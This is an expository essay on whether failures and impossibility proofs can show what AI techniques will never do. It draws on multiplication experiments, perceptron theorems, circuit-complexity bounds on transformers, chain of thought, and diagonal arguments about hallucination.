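# Can early evidence settle what a young AI technique will never do?

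## What it means to say that an AI technique cannot do something

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs, and researchers disagree sharply about how far LLMs can go. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, said LLMs would never reach humanlike intelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said there that AI models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. In a later talk, according to Brown University (2026), LeCun said that an industry with hundreds of billions invested in it was counting on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS".

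LeCun's statement is a limit claim, meaning a claim that a model, a design or a whole family of techniques cannot do a specific thing, now or ever. Such claims are hard to judge because the evidence comes from systems that developers replace every few months.

The difficulty is easier to see in a narrow claim, such as the claim that LLMs cannot multiply, than in one about human intelligence. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.2 model, each with billions of parameters, fail at multiplying two four-digit numbers. But whether the claim is true depends on what "LLMs" covers.

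### How a language model works

An LLM is built around a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The function takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. Developers train the model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next scores higher. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller sets of examples to make it useful for particular tasks.

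Almost all current LLMs use a design called the transformer. Its distinctive part is attention, which identifies which other positions in the text are relevant to each position and draws information from them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. It can do more computation on a problem by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of tokens. This is called chain of thought.

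Since late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers have trained models specifically to do this well. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, describes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model R1. DeepSeek took an existing model, gave it hard problems, and trained it to do more of whatever it did when it got the answer right and less of whatever it did when it got the answer wrong. This is reinforcement learning applied to chains of thought, or reasoning training for short. Developers also connect models to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action.

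### One claim at six scopes

Bai and colleagues compared two very small transformers, each with two layers and four attention heads. One received standard fine-tuning on multiplication problems and their answers, and got less than 1% of the products of four-digit numbers right. The other started from examples that spelled out the partial products and running sums. Each round of training removed some of those steps until only the problem and the answer were left, and this network got 100% right. A larger network, with twelve layers, also stayed below 1% with standard fine-tuning.

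The cause lies in how the digits of a product depend on one another. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ and $b_0, b_1, \ldots$. Digit $k$ of the product is then

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j,$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the place before. Through the carry, every partial product $a_i b_j$ with $i+j \le k$ bears on $c_k$, so the middle digits need information from many places at once. The network with standard training learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, then the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between. It had settled where small changes to its parameters no longer brought improvement. When the researchers added a training signal for the running sum, a network of this kind learned the whole task with no chain of thought at all.

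With those results in hand, the sentence "LLMs cannot multiply two four-digit numbers" comes apart into six claims.

| Scope | What the claim amounts to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One model | GPT-4, working without tools, fails at it | True |
| A training recipe | Standard fine-tuning does not teach it | True of the small networks |
| An architecture | No transformer can do it | False: a two-layer one does |
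| A model with tools | An LLM that can run a calculator still fails | False |
| The whole paradigm | No system in the LLM family will ever do it | False: the two-layer transformer belongs to the family |
| Any machine | No computer can do it | False: a pocket calculator does |

Even the conclusion about the recipe needs care, because Bai and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt in which a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model levelled off at 95% accuracy. Anyone who concluded from GPT-4's failure that transformers cannot do the task would have been wrong, even though the measurement was sound.

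The larger claims shift in the same way, sometimes within one person's statements. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that human-level AI would not come "just by scaling up LLMs", which is a claim about one method. By December his claim was broader. According to a podcast summary that Kim (2025) reposted in *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI*, LeCun dismissed synthetic data, human-guided training and new reinforcement learning methods as well as scale. In November 2026 Yang Liang (2026), writing in Chinese for DoNews, reported LeCun's claim as one about training data, that text alone will never be enough. If a transformer trained on text and video together reached human level, that would not refute the claims of May 2025 and November 2026, but it would cast serious doubt on the one from Davos.

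### Why "can" and "never" need different evidence

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, set out what people in the field seem to mean by "can". A model $M$ can do $X$ if there is some set of conditions $B$ (a prompt, a way of picking tokens, a set of tools) under which it does $X$ reliably. "Cannot" therefore covers every possible set of conditions, and "never", said of a paradigm $P$, covers every future member of the family as well:

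$$\text{can: } \exists B\; R(M, X, B) \qquad\qquad \text{never: } \forall M \in P\;\, \forall B\; \neg R(M, X, B),$$

where $R$ stands for "reliably succeeds". One good demonstration settles the first statement. No number of failures settles the second, because the next prompt or the next model may succeed. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, wrote that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. On one language test, OpenAI's own researchers had measured GPT-3 at below chance. Better prompts took the same model above 70%.

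A correct answer does not always demonstrate an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, but nobody would credit it with abilities for that reason. They also describe Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen all of these vases before, with their labels. They define a model as able to do $X$ if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and they intend this definition to exclude such coincidences.

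Optimists face the same problem from the other side. One success would prove the claim "Some future LLM will do $X$", but no failure can refute it. So a record of failures, however long, cannot settle the dispute. To establish "never", a sceptic needs a reason that applies to every version. Carlini offers the comparison of trying to reach the moon by building taller towers or hot-air balloons, which physics shows cannot work. Carlini knows of no such law for LLMs, only a series of lines that people expected them not to cross. But Carlini also thinks that anyone who promises a machine that can do anything has to show that it is possible, though Carlini does not know who ultimately bears the burden of proof. Carlini expects some fundamental obstacle to turn up but cannot name it.

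Researchers can make "cannot" precise by tying it to a fixed model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as out of reach when a model with its current parameters and limited computation has a practically zero probability of answering correctly. It counts the model as capable once that probability passes a chosen threshold, and many of the interesting cases fall between the two. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent abilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can gain only through training. These definitions are usable, but they don't establish what the technique itself cannot do, since "absent" means only that this model would need more training.

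### Not now, no longer improving, never

Carlini insists on the difference between "can not" and "currently do not". People often confuse both with a third claim, that a technique has stopped improving. Each claim needs its own evidence. A well-run test can show that LLMs do not currently do $X$. Showing that they have stopped improving requires measurements over time, and only a general argument could show that they will never do $X$.

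The confusion matters because one of these claims can be true while another is false. Carlini recalls people saying in the autumn of 2024 that LLMs had hit a plateau at about the level of GPT-4. Then reasoning training arrived and LLM scores rose again. The people who saw a plateau may still have been right about the older recipe, since Carlini judged GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, to be only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark.

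Progress can also stop for reasons unrelated to what a technique can do. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in another four, and twelve people walked on the moon. Funding then shrank, and nobody went back for five decades, even though the rockets had not reached their limit. Steady improvement also does not prove that a technique has no limit, since each taller tower gets closer to the moon even though no tower can reach it.

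### Crossed lines and missing ones

It is surprisingly hard to establish that a system has done what critics thought impossible, often because the target is vague. Carlini objects to the термин "human level" by asking "at what?" People once took chess for a mark of general intelligence, and later the ability to write poetry or talk about history. Machines can now do all of these, yet Carlini wrote in 2025 that they were obviously not generally intelligent. One can call that moving the goalposts, or say that the old tests were poor measures of what people cared about and that nobody knew this until a machine passed them. Harding and Sharadin point out that some abilities, such as scientific discovery, cannot be tested in the standard way, because a test needs its correct answers in advance. When those answers do exist, they may have been in the training data, which puts the model in Kevin's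 position.

Carlini proposes committing beforehand to a specific limit. The candidates in the 2025 essay were that LLMs cannot learn a new game from its rules, cannot do better than their training data, cannot reason beyond a fixed number of steps, and cannot produce new knowledge. Carlini judged the first three already partly wrong. For instance, models trained on weak players' chess games came to play better than any game they learned from. The fourth seemed more likely to hold, though Carlini could not state it formally, because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open problem of Paul Erdős about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. A proof that no one had before is new knowledge in the ordinary sense, but a critic can still call it a recombination of known techniques, and the limit as stated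 does not rule that out.

Confirming that a limit will hold is even harder. A single wrong answer shows very little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, unstable output and software that misreads the answer as possible causes, and recommends looking for patterns across groups of similar questions. Even a consistent pattern may reflect the test conditions more than the model's underlying ability. For example, GPT-3 got much better at arithmetic when users put commas in the numbers. With commercial products, outside researchers may not know what hidden instructions or filters surround the model they are testing. An untried variant of a technique may also succeed where the tested ones failed. The failures of standard fine-tuning gave no sign that a two-layer network could multiply perfectly after someone taught it the steps and then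 took them away.

### When a changed technique is a different technique

Here, a paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic method and that researchers keep modifying. After enough changes, people no longer agree on whether it is still the same paradigm.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, discusses the leaked source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. One component has 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, and Marcus describes it as largely hand-written if-then rules of the kind that AI researchers wrote decades ago. Marcus concludes that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM", that its success vindicates 25 years of arguing for combining neural networks with explicit rules, and that "the paradigm has changed". Someone who considers an LLM with tools to be an LLM would see the same program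 as a triumph for LLMs, even if they agreed with Marcus about every line of the code. Marcus doesn't compare Claude Code with and without those rules, so how much of its success they explain remains open, but even that comparison wouldn't settle whether Claude Code should be called an LLM.

Harding and Sharadin propose that, for an individual model, whatever stays fixed across all the evaluations counts as part of the model, and that sufficiently complex machinery around it makes a new model. They regard where to draw this line as largely a matter of convention, but it decides who wins a bet about what the technique can do.

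Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, two machine learning researchers, have such a bet. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces Frankle's claim that a "Transformer-like model" will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush bet against it, thinking of S4, a rival design known as a state space model. By October 2022, in CS224U's *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush*, Rush expected to lose, partly because training at scale costs so much that companies avoid risky changes of design. The host asked whether a diffusion model, which produces its output by refining noise step by step, would count if it were made of transformer blocks. Rush was not sure and said they would have to ask Frankle.

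Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* uses a stricter definition, which counts any network in which attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens, including a simplified form called linear attention. That definition includes Rush's diffusion model. Awkwardly, it also includes some state space models, because they can be rewritten as linear attention. In an April 2026 copy of the Manifold page, forecasters put Frankle's chances at 64%. On a similar question about "transformer models" at another site, Metaculus (2024), forecasters put the chance at 98% in October 2025. The dates and forecasters differ as well as the wording, so the gap cannot measure the effect of the definition alone.

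Either side can define its terms so that it never loses. If "LLM" means a bare text predictor with no tools and no reasoning training, a claim about the limits of LLMs is easier to defend but has little bearing on the products that leading companies now sell. If it means anything with a transformer in it, supporters of LLMs can take credit for almost any rival that succeeds. Frankle and Rush set a date for settling their disagreement, but they left it to themselves to agree on what "Transformer-like" means.

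## What mathematical proofs of impossibility show

A mathematical proof can rule out every member of a class at once, including members that nobody has built yet. It can therefore justify the word "never", which no number of failed tests can do. AI has had such proofs since 1969, when *Perceptrons*, by Minsky and Papert, proved limits on an early kind of neural network. The theorems are correct, but many people wrongly concluded from them that neural networks had no future.

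### A perceptron and four figures

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, decides whether a picture has some property by adding up pieces of evidence. Take a grid of black and white squares and let $X$ be the set of black ones. The perceptron contains many small tests $\varphi$, each of which depends on some of the squares and yields 1 or 0. It multiplies each result by a weight $\alpha_\varphi$, adds up the products, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

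$$\psi(X) = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \sum_{\varphi} \alpha_\varphi\, \varphi(X) > \theta.$$

For example, a perceptron can tell whether a seesaw with pebbles on some of its seven positions tips to the right. Position $i$ gets the weight $i-4$, and the threshold is 0. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold, but not the tests, which the designer fixes.

Minsky and Papert restricted the tests a perceptron could use, because a single unrestricted test could examine the whole picture and give the answer by itself, leaving no impossibility to prove. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each test depends only on points within some fixed distance of one another. They proved that no such perceptron can tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

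The proof needs only four figures. Each has three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short vertical stroke at each end joining either the top two bars or the bottom two. In $X_{00}$, both strokes join the top pair, so the bottom bar is loose and the figure is disconnected. Moving only the left stroke to the bottom pair ($X_{10}$) or only the right stroke ($X_{01}$) connects all three bars. Moving both ($X_{11}$) leaves the top bar loose, so the figure is disconnected again.

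The bars are so long that no test covers both ends. Let $S$ be the perceptron's total for $X_{00}$, minus the threshold. Moving the left stroke affects only the tests near the left end and changes the total by some amount $a$. Moving the right stroke changes it by $b$, whatever is happening on the left. To classify all four figures correctly, the perceptron must satisfy

$$S \le 0, \qquad S + a > 0, \qquad S + b > 0, \qquad S + a + b \le 0.$$

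The inequalities $S \le 0$ and $S + b > 0$ imply that $b$ is positive. Since $S + a$ is also positive, so is $S + a + b$. A perceptron that gets the other three figures right must therefore call $X_{11}$ connected. Better training cannot help, because no weights classify all four figures correctly.

It is hard to guess which properties will cause this trouble. A perceptron can detect convexity with tests that each depend on only three points, because a figure fails to be convex exactly when it contains two points but misses one on the line between them. Connectedness sounds about as difficult, but no fixed number of points per test is enough to detect it. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), a modern walk through the book's mathematics, restates the result that on a grid of $|R|$ squares, some test must depend on a number of squares that grows at least as fast as the cube root of $|R|$.

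### What a second layer changes

The same contradiction appears in a smaller case, exclusive or (XOR), the function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit receives the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly and outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$. To compute XOR, it would need $0 \le \theta$, $w_1 > \theta$, $w_2 > \theta$ and $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$. Adding the two middle conditions and using the first gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$, which contradicts the last.

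Two units feeding a third can compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first unit outputs $h_1 = 1$ when $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$, the second outputs $h_2 = 1$ when $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$, and the third outputs 1 when $h_1 - h_2 > 0.5$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ (at least one) | $h_2$ (both) | $h_1 - h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
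| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A perceptron in Minsky and Papert's sense can compute XOR if one of its tests depends on both inputs. Liu writes the function as $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, where the product $x_1x_2$ is such a test. XOR is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of black squares in a grid is odd. A perceptron that computes parity must include a test that depends on every square, so the difficulty grows with the number of inputs.

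### The theorem and the hunch

None of these proofs covered networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion about those, in a passage near the end of the book that Olazaran (1991) quotes in full in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, including the theorem that training will eventually find correct weights if any exist, would carry over to a version with many layers. They called this view "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem, but readers did not always treat it as only a judgement.

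The hunch had some basis. As Olazaran recounts, researchers in the 1960s knew that networks with more layers could make more powerful classifications, but they had no good way to train them. If the XOR network above gives a wrong answer, for example, it is unclear whether to adjust $h_1$, $h_2$ or the output unit. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, solves this problem. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Then it works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight in each layer contributed to the error.

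Backpropagation worked well enough, on enough problems, to show that the hunch in *Perceptrons* about multilayer networks was wrong. It did so without refuting any of the book's theorems or supplying the missing learning theorem, since it comes with no general guarantee of finding the right weights.

David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for "the final structure". He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so failing at parity hardly disqualified a model of human perception. This second objection is weaker because it only excuses the failure. The first was right, but in 1970 Block could support it only by suggesting that multilayer networks might do interesting things once someone had the mathematics to analyse them.

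Olazaran's history does not support the popular story that the book by itself ended neural network research for more than a decade. The group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and moved to robotics based on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Bernard Widrow, who led another of the main groups, had turned to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract large grants "well before" the book came out. Growth in American science funding had also slowed from about 1965. Many of the book's arguments were circulating before it was published, and Rosenblatt had openly discussed the connectedness problem. Olazaran treats the book as the last of several causes of the decline. It gave people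 who already doubted neural networks a proof to point to, and by 1969 few researchers were left in the field to answer it.

### Transformers that answer at once

The modern counterpart is a set of theorems about transformers. Researchers prove them by comparing a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that carries signals from input to output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, but the depth may not grow. These circuits therefore solve a problem in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, by doing many operations in parallel.

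A transformer that must answer immediately has a similar structure. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at once. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the number of bits it uses for each internal number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Attention takes weighted averages, which majority gates can compute, and because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth.

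A transformer of this kind therefore cannot solve systems of linear equations or check every sort of grammar for arbitrarily long inputs, unless TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Almost nobody believes that it does, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still lists the question as open. The bound also applies only to exact solutions and sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a practical transformer might handle shorter inputs without difficulty.

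The result also depends on how one models a transformer mathematically. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the internal numbers have a fixed number of bits, the transformer falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, which lacks majority gates. With unlimited precision it can become much more powerful, though most researchers consider that unrealistic. The theorems therefore describe several different models, none of which exactly matches the transformers that run in data centres.

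### What writing out the steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their proof would no longer apply if a transformer could read its own earlier output while producing an answer, as a model does when it uses chain of thought. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they showed that the power this adds depends on how many intermediate tokens the model may write for an input of length $n$.

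| Intermediate tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with a very small memory, of about $\log n$ bits |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The proof for the bottom row shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each new token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it must work out which symbol the machine is reading. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and uses the symbol written then to produce the next token.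 With enough tokens, it can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including those that a transformer probably cannot do when it answers at once.

Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered design for this construction. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a later result, from 2026, that transformers with softmax attention, the kind in common use, can simulate any Turing machine if their chain of thought has no length limit. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) explains that looped transformers, which run the same layers over and over before producing a token, can also perform polynomial-time computations, so chain of thought is not the only way around the proven limits.

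These results give optimists only limited support. They prove that suitable weights exist but leave open whether training will ever find them. For example, Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer could multiply perfectly with the right weights, but standard fine-tuning never found them. A polynomial number of steps can also be very large, such as $n^{10}$, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that running a large transformer for polynomially many steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

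*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) provides some experimental support for the contrast. In one test, models had to combine a long series of operations, with five possible answers. Without chain of thought, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing. A chain of thought consisting of the partial results removed the difficulty.

### The profession of John's mother

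Another line of proof concerns how much information can pass through a single layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another. For example, a prompt lists the mother of each of $n$ people and the profession of each of $n$ women, then asks for the profession of John's mother.

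The proof has three characters. Faye knows everyone's profession (a function $f$), Grace knows everyone's mother ($g$), and Xavier knows the name in the question ($x$) and has to work out the profession of that person's mother, $f(g(x))$. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question depends on Helen, so she has to describe all of $f$. With $n$ people and $n$ possible professions, there are $n^n$ possible functions, so a full description takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two different functions produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell them apart.

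An attention layer puts the tokens that list the professions in Faye's position. They can affect the result only through the sums that attention computes, which come to $d+1$ numbers for each attention head, where $d$ is the size of the head's output. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, that is $H(d+1)p$ bits. If this is less than $n \log_2 n$, the layer must sometimes be wrong, and for randomly chosen functions and questions its error rate is at least

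$$\frac{n \log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\,n \log_2 n}.$$

A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, roughly the dimensions of a layer in GPT-3, can pass on 198,144 bits. The bound takes effect once $n$ exceeds about 14,000, which requires a prompt of some 28,000 sentences. At $n = 20{,}000$ it guarantees an error rate of at least 10%, and this guaranteed minimum never exceeds a third for any $n$. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so this theorem cannot explain any mistake GPT-3 made.

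The proof also does not apply to a whole model, because it covers one layer and real models have dozens. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they agree that a short chain of thought can plausibly get round the problem for a single composition, with the model first writing down that John's mother is Helen and then looking up Helen. For long chains of lookups, they prove that the number of intermediate tokens one layer needs grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. Replacing the transformer would not necessarily help, because *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the single-layer bound to state space models, the family that includes S4, which Sasha Rush favours.

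Peng and colleagues also offered an explanation for why LLMs struggle to multiply long numbers. They argued that multiplication is a case of evaluating a circuit, and that transformers that answer at once cannot evaluate every circuit if a standard conjecture holds. But a special case can be easy even when the general problem is hard. Multiplication lies inside TC⁰, so this theorem gives no reason to think that a transformer cannot do it, and Bai and colleagues built one that multiplies four-digit numbers.

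In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Chen, Peng and Wu gave the first proof of a limit on transformers with several layers that doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture. For any fixed number of layers $L$, they describe a chain of lookups that a transformer with $L$ layers cannot complete unless it is very wide. A small transformer can complete the same task with $L+1$ layers, or with one layer and $L$ steps of chain of thought.

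This is a real mathematical advance, but the bound does not limit present models. It applies when $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers of the size used above, that requires a prompt of more than $10^{1300}$ tokens, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Each further layer raises the required length enormously. Other proofs might apply to shorter prompts.

### The proof that every model hallucinates

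A better design might escape any of the limits discussed so far. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim that no design can escape hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. Their proof assumes only that language models are computer programs, whereas the argument that small errors compound as a model writes depends on how LLMs generate text.

They assume that each prompt $s$ has exactly one correct output, $f(s)$, and count any other output as a hallucination. Now list all the models in some class, $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$, and all possible prompts, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. A table of their answers might begin like this:

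| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_0$ | **yes** | no | no |
| $h_1$ | yes | **yes** | no |
| $h_2$ | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer $f$ | no | no | yes |

Changing each answer on the diagonal gives a function $f$ that model $h_0$ gets wrong on $s_0$, model $h_1$ on $s_1$, and so on for every model in the list. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which he originally used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. The result is stronger if $f(s_i)$ differs from the answers of all the models up to $h_i$, because each model $h_k$ is then wrong about every prompt from $s_k$ onwards, which is infinitely many. Training does not help, because the list can include every model at every stage of its training.

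*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents this as a proof that an LLM will hallucinate on some queries no matter how large or well trained it is. That is true in the formal sense, but it is equally true of a chess program, a search engine or any system LeCun would build instead of an LLM. The theorem therefore belongs in the bottom row of the earlier table of scopes, "any machine", and can't be used to show that LLMs are a worse route to intelligence than some other kind of program.

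The proof also defines the correct answers as whatever contradicts the models, rather than taking them from facts such as whether sharks are fish. It shows only that, for any list of models, some function gives such answers. It does not show that the facts people ask about behave like that function.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. This is possible because an infinite set of prompts can have a very small total probability. For instance, a model that was wrong about every prompt longer than a billion characters and right about all the rest would fail on infinitely many prompts, but no user would ever notice. Their theorem may require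 more data than anyone could collect, but it shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain why today's chatbots make things up.

A simpler way around the proof is to let the program decline to answer. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per prompt, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. If it were always acceptable, a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, and the diagonal argument would fail, because no choice of $f$ could make that reply wrong. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI made this point in 2025 with a slightly more useful program, which has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to anything that neither can handle.

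Such a program would make a poor assistant. The diagonal argument has no bearing on how many questions a model can answer at a given error rate, which is what matters in practice. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to the way developers score their models. Most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model that guesses will score higher than one that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain. If they are right, a good part of the problem comes from how developers grade models, which they can change.

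### The claim that learning human-level AI is intractable

The most ambitious argument of this kind concerns building human-level AI by machine learning. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who can choose any learning method and has as many examples of human behaviour as they can use. The engineer must find a program of limited size that does somewhat better than chance at responding to situations as a person might. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that this task, as they define it, is intractable. Under standard assumptions, the time any method needs to solve it in general grows out of reach as the situations become more complex. They concluded that attempts to reach human-level AI in this way will fail.

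Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. A problem is intractable in this sense if no efficient method works for every possible case. Here the cases are all the patterns of behaviour that the examples might follow, including patterns with no structure that a learner could exploit. Human behaviour is one pattern, or a narrow family of them, and it might be among the easy cases. Guerzhoy argued that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the fact that each learning system is better at finding some patterns than others.

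Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, though it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn. Logical satisfiability, the task of finding values that make a complicated formula true, is a standard example of a problem that is intractable in the worst case, yet Peng and colleagues observe that programs can solve some very large instances that arise in practice. That took decades of work on methods suited to those instances. A worst-case theorem cannot establish whether human behaviour has enough structure for similar progress, because that depends on people and learning systems.

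### When the step from theorem to technique is safe

Each of these arguments joins a theorem to an assumption. The theorem is about a precisely defined class $D$, such as diameter-limited perceptrons or transformers that answer at once. The assumption is that the real technique $P$, with all its future versions, lies inside that class:

$$\forall m \in D:\ m \text{ cannot do } X, \qquad P \subseteq D \qquad \Longrightarrow \qquad \forall m \in P:\ m \text{ cannot do } X.$$

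The intractability argument assumes that the task, learning human behaviour, is as hard as the worst case of the defined problem. This assumption is a forecast about what engineers will do, or a judgement about what the world is like, so nobody can prove it. The conclusion can therefore still be false even if the mathematics is perfect.

A forecast based on an impossibility proof is safe when the system it covers stays the same. Suppose a company sells a filter, built on a small transformer, that must label each message "allowed" or "blocked" in a single step. A bound on transformers that answer in one step applies to that filter until the company changes it, although one should still check whether the bound takes effect at realistic message lengths. Engineers can also use the bound to see what kind of change might help. The perceptron theorems suggested giving the tests a wider view or adding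 layers, and the TC⁰ bound suggested adding more steps in sequence.

The forecast is equally safe when the class contains every computer program. No future LLM will be able to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can. But a limit this broad also applies to every rival technique. If a computer could simulate the human brain, the limit applies to people too, and it doesn't prevent them from being intelligent.

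Most disputes about LLMs fall between these cases, where the class is narrower than all programs and the technique is still changing. A forecast there is only as good as the reasons for thinking developers will keep the feature on which the proof depends. Parallelism, which Merrill and Sabharwal pointed to in 2022, was a good candidate for such a feature, because it makes transformers easy to train at enormous scale. It also keeps them inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, which might be a basic weakness of building ever larger models.

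Developers kept the parallel design within each step but ran it for thousands of steps in sequence. Researchers had been experimenting with written intermediate steps since at least 2021, well before reasoning training. The 2022 theorem still matters because a model that has to work through a long series of dependent steps uses tokens, time and money to do so. Some theorists now study how many tokens such work requires. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2025 paper that calculates the minimum number that certain idealised transformers must write to solve various standard problems correctly.

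## What arguments from the design of language models show

Most people who expect LLMs to hit a limit argue from how the models work, not from a theorem. They say the design lacks something that intelligence needs, so some ability will stay out of reach. If every future version lacks the same thing, the argument covers systems that nobody has built yet, as a proof would. But it assumes without proof that models with this design lack that thing, and that lacking it would make them fail.

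### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds of language, such as strings of letters, and meaning as the link between those forms and what people intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Human readers use experience to link the word "coconut" to actual coconuts, but a system that has only seen text has no such experience.

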